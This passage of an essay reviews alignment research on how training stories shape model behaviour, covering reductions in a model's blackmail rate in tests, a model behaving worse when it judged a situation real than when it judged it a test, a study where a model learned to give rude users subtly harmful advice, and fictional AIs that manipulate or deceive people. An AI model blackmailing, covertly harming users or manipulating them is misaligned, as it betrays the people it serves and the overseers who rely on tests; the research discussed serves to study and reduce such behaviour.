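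The researchers therefore had a model write stories about superintelligent AIs that followed Anthropic's constitution. None was specifically about blackmail. Some explained the AI's reasons and showed it setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Training on about 12,000 such stories, in addition to other documents, cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With the best mixture of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

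This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Anthropic had also found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, and more when it stated that the situation was real. One might expect the reverse if Claude had thought it was playing a part in a drama, although a model could follow the pattern of a story without recognising it as one. An AI company also has an interest in blaming fiction for its model's behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues also blame gaps in Anthropic's own training.

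Instead of stories, their most efficient method used conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas. This worked about as well as training on a much larger set of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, and reasoned well about ethics. Those examples lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 3%, but only to 15% when they left out the ethical reasoning. Perhaps the stories helped for the same reason, because their narrators explained why the AI acted as it did.

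Researchers have also tried to widen the range of beings that a model cares about, which Hanna's definition of "human" makes fatally narrow for CelestAI. For *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they generated 2,500 documents linking compassion for sentient creatures with being a helpful AI assistant. The documents describe businesses and other projects that do better because they consider animal welfare, but contain no instruction to care about animals. A model might learn from this that compassion is useful, which would do little to protect an alien species that was more useful to CelestAI as raw material.

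A story can influence a model even if it contains no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model did the same in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

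The model also picked up more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters often brought up bees and dismissive ones often brought up crows, and the model mostly adopted the habit of bringing up bees. Characters from universities such as Yale and Cambridge also influenced it more than otherwise identical characters from less famous universities.

If this holds for novels, an obvious villain such as the Terminator may be a less harmful example than CelestAI, which manipulates people while being patient, friendly and eager to help. Flere-Imsaho, the drone that helps Gurgeh and deceives him throughout, might be a bad influence for the same reason. None of these experiments tested the Culture novels, *Three Worlds Collide* or *Friendship Is Optimal*. The ten Culture books total perhaps two million tokens, or 0.0004% of a training set of 500 billion, so one copy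 of each would probably make little difference. To measure the stories' influence, researchers could train copies of one model on equal, much larger amounts of new fiction, with one copy for the style of Banks, one for Iceman and one for an unrelated novelist. They could then compare how each copy treats a lonely user who asks whether to give up his friends.
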